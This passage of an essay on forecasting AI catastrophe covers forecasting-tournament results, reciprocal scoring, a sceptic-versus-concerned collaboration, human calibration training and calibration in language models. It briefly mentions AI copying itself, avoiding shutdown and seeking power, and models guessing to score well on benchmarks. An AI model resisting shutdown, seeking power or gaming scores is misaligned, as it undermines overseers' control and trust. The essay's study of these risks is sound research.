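|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
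| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters' on each question. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would probably miss on every question. The combined evidence is therefore closer in strength to a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Four independent results would favour them by about 65 to 1.

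The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

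Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still didn't beat extending the trend.

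Neither rule is useful for forecasting AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened so far, so both rules predict that none ever will, and they would have predicted the same about any other kind of disaster before it first happened.

The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, because the participants differed little in accuracy and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, the results don't support dismissing the AI experts' fears on the ground that superforecasters have better judgement. On the AI questions scored so far, the experts did better than the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing before these results, thought that anyone who trusted the tournament's risk estimates should prefer the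 superforecasters', because domain experts had done worse in earlier research.

However, someone can forecast benchmarks correctly and still be wrong about catastrophe. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether a serious failure would end in humanity losing power, and results on mathematics tests aren't evidence about that.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

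### Forecasts with 25 years to come true

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting, and good records of long-range forecasts are scarce. Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge or depended on information that was hard to obtain.

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, had one usable set of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidates would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022.

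| Subject | Events within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 forecasts (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 9 of 40 forecasts (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution, which means they were better at telling likely new nuclear powers from unlikely ones. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors increased with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. Specialist knowledge can therefore improve forecasts made decades ahead on some subjects.

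It is unclear which of the two subjects AI resembles more. Nuclear programmes take years and leave signs that a specialist can recognise, such as reactors and earlier attempts. AI experts can similarly track the growth of computing power, but this is a better guide to how capable AI will become than to whether people will keep control of it. Tetlock and colleagues also chose the two subjects because both change slowly, unlike AI.

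The study was small and rushed. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Forecasts of 0.1% and 3% would both be recorded as zero, so we can't use the study to choose between the tournament's two medians.

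### Scoring forecasters against one another

The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue for this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They suggest dividing forecasters with good records into two groups and awarding larger prizes for forecasts closer to the other group's median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters share a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who departed from it alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues rule out the first two by assuming that at least one forecaster always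 works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects the others who do so to reach the same answer, which makes hard work the only way to win.

The researchers tested the method on questions that did resolve. They recruited 1,284 people online, who each made ten forecasts in June 2021 about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers told one randomly chosen group (the Brier group) that the most accurate forecasters by Brier score would win $100, and another (the reciprocal group) that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had the same chance of a prize whatever they wrote. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the group with no incentive.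 On a second measure, which also scored how people described their uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder when the facts are easy to find. Anyone can look up last week's oil price and expect a superforecaster to have done the same. The case for the method is weaker with AI risk, because people who study it at length reach different answers and know that they disagree.

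The paper's own model shows why this matters. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best report f is then

f = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) ÷ (α + π).

In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence about the same fact and has no reason to expect other people's evidence to differ from their own. The two quantities in the formula are therefore equal, and she reports what she believes. But if she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best report is 3.8%.

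Karger and colleagues offer partial remedies. If everyone in the pool has an excellent record, a forecaster has less reason to think the others are biased. If large teams share what they find, she is also less likely to know something the other side has missed. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. These remedies help when people disagree because they have seen different facts, but do little when two groups have read the same arguments and still disagree.

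The tournament's participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so the prize gave them no reason to distort their own numbers, but also little reason to get them right. Narayanan and Kapoor add that now that the tournament's medians are public, anyone in a future contest can start from 3% or 0.38% and make small adjustments. The forecasts might then converge without any new evidence about AI.

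In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are optimistic about the method but acknowledge that its benefits might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for comparing policies. In 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The researchers asked them to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Without that assumption, a forecaster might reason that governments impose mask mandates when a pandemic is severe, and so predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, someone who thinks a slowdown in AI development would reduce the risk may expect one only after a frightening accident, and so give a higher probability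 of catastrophe with a slowdown than without one.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

Another approach is to ask people who disagree what evidence would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

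In that time, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics'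 was 2450.

The participants searched for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The institute calculated that for a typical pair, one from each side, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

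Averages don't show how much a particular answer might change someone's estimate. The institute gives two examples of questions that are roughly as informative as the better cruxes, each with a 20% chance of being answered yes.

| Participant | Estimate now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average to the current one. Consistent credences require this, because a person who expected the evidence to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it. Large changes therefore have to come from answers that the person considers unlikely. The examples involve different questions because the concerned group gave most weight to whether researchers would learn to align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics gave most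 weight to whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or be caught seeking power.

The institute had hoped to find better cruxes, but it points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Evidence by 2030 could show which side understood AI better in the 2020s, but both would still have to decide how much that revealed about 2100.

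The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave 40%. Some sceptics also found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

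### "Too unreliable to inform policy"

Narayanan and Kapoor think these difficulties make the estimates unfit for use in public policy. They don't object in principle to giving a probability to a unique event, or to academics and companies making such forecasts. But a government has to justify its restrictions to the public, and they think no forecaster can provide that justification.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" considers three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count past cases. Extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents have all served as comparisons for AI, but none of them shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large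 ones, and physics indicates how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers AI research and the response of governments. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which a good record could support. But few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting an alien landing.

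This is the strongest published case against the numbers, and the tournament supports much of it. After months of argument, well-informed people's typical estimates of extinction still differed by a factor of eight, and none of them had a tested model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That conclusion is harder to accept because, as one reader objected in a comment under the essay, the uncertainty applies in both directions. The claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a forecast about AI with no reference class, theory or record behind it. Evidence too weak to support an estimate of 20% is also too weak to support one of 0.12%.

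They anticipate part of this objection in a footnote, where they argue that people who give high estimates carry the burden of proof because those estimates are being used to justify restrictions. That is a reasonable view about who should have to justify a law, but it doesn't make a low probability more accurate. Societies also assign the burden differently across fields. A company that wants to sell a new medicine, for example, has to show that it is safe before regulators allow it on the market.

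They also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI can change the world, and people drawn to forecasting often already worry about existential risk. These are fair reasons for suspicion, although selection can also work in the other direction. Their argument about scoring is less convincing. They say that because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes underestimates of rare events, an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But they explain in another footnote that the best report is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%. That is about 500 times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it follows from the forecaster's beliefs and isn't inflated by the scoring rule.

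If governments abandoned the numbers, they would also have to rely on words, and people differ at least as much in how they interpret those. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower (0.015%). They tell the story to show that people misread probabilities, but a listener who had heard only "techno-optimist" could not have discovered the misunderstanding.

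Another comment under the essay raises a problem that may be more serious for policy. To know how much a measure would reduce the risk, a government needs an estimate of the risk without the measure. For an asteroid, this baseline is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving their products. Unlike a single p(doom), forecasts that compare two specific policies avoid some of this difficulty.

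### The state of the evidence in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of AI forecasting, published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review is mainly about when AGI will arrive, but most of its points about calibration also apply to forecasts of risk.

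Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and good calibration on precise short-term questions doesn't guarantee it on vague long-term ones. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is almost no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each should get. The tournament's results provide a little evidence, but they come from short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

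They rate the growth of computing power and investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, as highly robust signals, but they give specific dates for AGI a low rating. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, and a consistent signal can still mislead. Forecasters who share sources and social circles may all move their dates in the same direction for the same bad reason.

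A forecast of catastrophe by 2050 usually depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so it has the same weaknesses. It also depends on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals and whether people could stop them, and neither computing power nor investment measures those things directly. Data on computing power and investment, though robust, are therefore better evidence that the risk is becoming urgent to assess than that the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

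Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a computer chip and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of disaster can instead help prevent the disaster. If a government reads a 20% estimate and imposes strict controls, and no catastrophe follows, the outcome will count against the estimate even if the controls prevented the catastrophe. The forecaster could avoid this by making the 20% estimate conditional on no new controls. But once the government imposes controls, the condition is false and nobody can score the forecast.

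## Calibration training for people

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe resolve too late for the forecasters to learn from them. Forecasters can instead train on questions that already have answers, or soon will, in the hope that their forecasts about AI also improve. Psychologists have tried this kind of training since the 1950s. A few hours of it usually makes people less overconfident on the kind of question they practise, but the benefit often shrinks or disappears on other kinds of question.

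### What trainees do

A trainee answers a batch of questions and gives a probability with each answer. For a true-or-false statement, the trainee picks an answer and gives a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For a quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, the trainee gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The trainer then plots how often the answers were right at each level of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated person, this calibration curve is a straight diagonal line. A trainee who gives 20 answers at 90% confidence and gets only 14 right has probably been overconfident, since a calibrated person would do that badly about 1% of the time.

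Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a commercial course that includes a betting exercise. The trainee imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that their answer is right, or spin a wheel that pays out with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they would rather spin the wheel, they are less sure than they claimed, and they lower their stated confidence until they have no preference. The course also teaches trainees to assume their answer is wrong and explain how that could have happened.

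This last technique is a form of "considering the opposite". In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. They suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and ignore the rest.

Forecasting courses also teach people to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses Iraq in 2003 as an example. About 13% of countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East did, yet American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had them. The base rate couldn't settle the matter, because the agencies also had evidence about Iraq itself. But to raise the probability from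 13% to 95%, that evidence would have to be about 130 times more likely if Iraq had the weapons than if it didn't. Asking whether it was that strong might have exposed the mistake.

Another rule is to average several estimates, including one's own from different occasions. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on Monday and 40% on Thursday, with no news in between. The Brier score of the average, 30%, is 0.01 better than the average score of the two forecasts, whether or not the event happens. The gain is always the square of half the difference between the two forecasts.

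### The 1980 experiments

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

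Learning this fast suggests that people picked up something simple, such as saying 80% when they felt 90% sure. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports a later test that supports this interpretation. Between three months and a year after training, 15 of the trainees answered 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people. Twelve untrained people and eight experts on calibration research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, answered the same questions.

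| Group | Answers right | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reliability term (lower is better) | Right when "certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 85% |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 96% |
| Calibration experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 97% |

The trained group had the best calibration and claimed certainty for about 10% of their answers, compared with 22% in the untrained group. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and only the trained people and the experts were told to be as well calibrated as possible.

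All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected. Years earlier, before anyone at their institute had studied calibration, a similar group of colleagues had been severely overconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also divided the questions into an easier and a harder half. People got 81% of the easier ones right and 58% of the harder ones, so someone whose confidence fully tracked difficulty would have been about 23 points more confident on the easier half. The trained group's confidence rose only 0.30 times as much as their accuracy, no better than the untrained group's 0.37. For the experts, the ratio was 0.60.

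Training changed people's average confidence but did not help them tell easy questions from hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trained group might have been lucky, because the test was about as hard as the training, and the group got roughly two-thirds of the answers right in both. On a much harder test, the group would probably have been overconfident again.

### Feedback on the job

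Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who learn calibration through their work. Kelly and Mandel list them alongside racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups that get timely feedback and have excellent calibration. By contrast, studies have found overconfidence in doctors making diagnoses, cancer specialists predicting the results of clinical trials and executives predicting the stock market.

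A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 3,650 results in ten years, while someone forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 gets none. But comparing professions doesn't prove that feedback explains the difference in calibration, because weather forecasters also have excellent data and computer models, and their questions hardly change from one day to the next.

### The Good Judgment Project

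The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute its success to training, teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters together, and the formulas that combined everyone's forecasts.

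The project assigned people to training at random, so the part of the gain due to training can be isolated. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. In the first year, some forecasters took a module on probability, which covered base rates, averaging and common errors such as overconfidence. Others took a module on imagining scenarios, and a control group had no training. Each module took about 45 minutes. The project later merged the two and added lessons on politics, but the training never took more than an hour.

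Chang and colleagues report the results for people who forecast alone. They use Brier's original scale, on which the worst score is 2.

| Year | Training | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12 | Scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | Both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | Politics added | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
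| 2014–15 | Nearly the same | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

An effect that lasts for most of a year is impressive for less than an hour of training, and it appeared every year with a new set of questions. But it was much smaller than the advantage of the superforecasters, whom the project picked from the top 2% of the first year's forecasters and put in teams with each other. In the second year, forecasts from the first week of a question scored 0.46 for untrained individuals, 0.42 for trained ones and 0.25 for superforecasters, so training closed about a fifth of the gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters.

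Some of the gain from training may come from extra attention to the questions. In the third year, trained people made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained people made 1.9, and people who revised more often were more accurate. For the first two years, Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after accounting for how often and how early people forecast.

Experience alone did little to improve scores. In the second year, untrained people who had already spent a year in the tournament, and had been able to see their scores, averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. Feedback on a hundred varied political questions may be harder to learn from than feedback on a hundred rain forecasts.

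In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes, the source of base rates, were more accurate. Use of the lessons on politics was not associated with greater accuracy. These are correlations, and people may have used base rates mostly where good ones were easy to find.

In a smaller study from outside the project, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. They found that less than half an hour of their more challenging training modestly improved calibration and accuracy. They describe the study as exploratory, and the result depends on statistically matching similar students.

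### What gets better

A better Brier score can come from better calibration, better resolution or both. Training in the Good Judgment Project improved both, but the statistical evidence was stronger for resolution. Mellers and colleagues found that the effect on calibration was barely significant in each of the two years (p = 0.04 and just under 0.05), while the effect on resolution had p < 0.001 in both. A later analysis of the tournament by Don Moore and colleagues (cited by Kelly and Mandel) found that trained people were better calibrated because they were less overconfident.

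Forecasters were still overconfident. Their 100% forecasts were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of a question's life, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

Different kinds of teaching seem to affect calibration and resolution separately. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) gave some people feedback on their own performance and taught others about the subject of the questions. Performance feedback reduced only overconfidence, while teaching the subject improved only people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is close to resolution. The Good Judgment training may have improved resolution because looking up base rates is a way of learning about the subject.

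Kelly and Mandel's trial, published in 2024, raises the most serious doubt about what calibration courses teach. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the commercial course, which takes three to four hours. In each test, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities and answered 20 questions by giving a 90% range for one city's population.

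Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true-or-false answers. Afterwards their ranges were much better, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Averaged over both tasks, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 21 points before the course and by only 1 point after it. The final gap was so small because overconfidence on the ranges offset underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. The published averages imply that the "90%" ranges still contained the true value less than about 76% of the time.

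Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, whether or not they had been overconfident. If it had taught them to judge their own knowledge better, confidence should have risen where it was too low, and people who improved on one task should have tended to improve on the other. The correlation between the two improvements was −0.06, which is effectively zero. The study had no untrained control group, so something other than the course may have caused some of the change, but practice alone would not obviously make people worse on one task and better on the other.

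Kelly and Mandel mention an analysis of more than 2,000 real forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. A calibration course that lowers everyone's confidence would make such forecasts less useful.

Training may also reduce noise, meaning random variation in a person's estimates. Suppose a forecaster judges many events that each have a 10% chance, and depending on her mood, she says 0% for half of them and 20% for the other half. Her average is right, so she has no bias, but her expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if she always said 10%. On a calibration curve, the noise looks like ordinary miscalibration, because the events she gave 0% and the events she gave 20% both happen 10% of the time. Steadier judgement can therefore improve measured calibration without correcting any bias.

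Estimates of AI risk are noisy too, as Carlsmith found with his own. A forecaster could remove much of this noise, without waiting for an outcome, by writing down an estimate on several days and averaging the results. Averaging wouldn't correct an error that was present every day.

### Does the skill carry over to AI catastrophe?

One argument that training transfers to new subjects is that the same short course helped with Good Judgment forecasts of resignations, missile tests and no-fly zones, so it must have taught something more general than facts about one country. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) found that training on general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their memories as eyewitnesses, and those two tasks differ much more than two political questions do.

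Some of what the courses teach also needs no feedback. The scenario module taught people that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. Forecasters can catch real mistakes with similar consistency checks, such as whether their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is at least as high as their probability of one by 2050.

However, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the training didn't transfer at all to some tasks, and Kelly and Mandel found no link between improvements on two tasks about the same subject. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe differs much more from the practice questions than those tasks differed from each other. The Good Judgment questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and at most 418. Most had useful precedents, and forecasters soon learned the answers.

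True-or-false calibration exercises use confidence levels from 50% to 100%, and range exercises usually use 90%. Neither gives people much practice in choosing between 0.4% and 3%, which are roughly the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts gave for extinction by 2100.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that someone with consistent beliefs should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

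A forecaster might face 20 questions about AI that all depend on how quickly the technology improves. She thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each event has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. She should therefore give every event a 50% chance, but she should also expect either about 18 or about 2 of them to happen, and 10 would be very unlikely. She can predict that her record will look badly calibrated, even though every forecast was reasonable given what she knew. If she learned the answers one at a time, she would soon work out whether progress was fast or slow and change her later forecasts.

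Forecasts about AI are often related in this way, and the long-range ones get no feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". That seems too pessimistic for political forecasting, where an hour's training later produced clear benefits in the Good Judgment Project, but it fits AI catastrophe better. Training can plausibly make these estimates more consistent and less noisy, but the trials give little reason to think that a trained person's 3% is closer to the truth than an untrained person's.

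### Could training push estimates too low?

A forecaster who practises on questions where little changes may learn to expect little change everywhere. If the unusual outcome happens on one question in ten, someone who always says 10% will score 0.04 better on average than someone who always says 30%. The lower forecast is correct for those questions, but the record doesn't show whether it suits an event with no precedent. The scenario module in the Good Judgment training also explicitly warned against predicting too much change.

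One tournament question shows how this can go wrong. On 1 September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on the question than untrained individuals, scoring 1.44 against 1.31, about what constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would have scored.

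This is weak evidence of a harmful bias. It is a single event, and the trained people worked in teams while the untrained people worked alone, so teamwork could explain the difference. The lower forecasts may even have been right, since good forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to events that then happen. If the risk was 20% over the whole period and the same every day, only about a 4% chance remained by 11 December.

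The superforecasters' low estimates of AI catastrophe don't settle the question either. They underestimated AI progress, which is consistent with expecting too little change, but they differ from the AI experts in much more than training.

Training could also push estimates the other way. Becoming less confident, as Kelly and Mandel's analysts did, would raise an estimate of 0.1% and lower one of 99%. Starting from base rates would tend to lower both. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by training a randomly chosen half of a group and then asking everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is. This would show which way training moves the estimates, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

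## Calibration training for language models, and their forecasts of AI risk

People on calibration courses practise on a few dozen to a few thousand questions. Developers can train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on tens of thousands, adjusting the model as they go. This training has made some models much better calibrated on questions with known answers. Researchers now also ask language models how likely an AI catastrophe is, but that question has no known answer to train them on.

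### How to read a model's confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it is answering a multiple-choice question and gives "B" a probability of 0.8, researchers can take 80% as its confidence in B.

This works less well for open questions, because the probability of an answer is split among its many possible wordings. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic tried to get round this by having a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The results were encouraging, and the estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models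 to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but with poorer calibration.

A second method is to ask the model to state a percentage. Anyone can do this, even without access to the token probabilities, and it suits questions about AI risk, where the answer is itself a probability.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three different dates are a good sign that the model was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that a model is right, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every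 time.

The methods can also give conflicting results. Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and that reasoning usually determines the answer before they state it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this inflates the token probabilities of the final answer. In their main test, those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure they tried, but were far too high. As with the forecaster who says 90% when he should say 60%, a correction can recover the useful information in these probabilities.

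### Why models learn to guess

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Each prediction is usually penalized with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, so this stage pushes the model's probabilities towards real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that models should be fairly well calibrated after it.

A calibrated model can still hallucinate, which means stating plausible falsehoods. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training text, so it has to memorise the date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

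The further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant tends to damage its calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before this training, but the match was much worse afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One says "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The other guesses, scores about 70 and makes about 30 false statements. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard will choose the second model.

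Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. The guessing model's expected score falls to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the other model still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues want this change in the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the leaderboards that reward guessing.

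### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. To get a full probability, Damani and colleagues trained a model to state a percentage with each answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The standard reward, c, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

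reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for likelier answers. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 20%, their expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.04, so the model has no reason to give the worse answer just because it can be confident that the answer is wrong.

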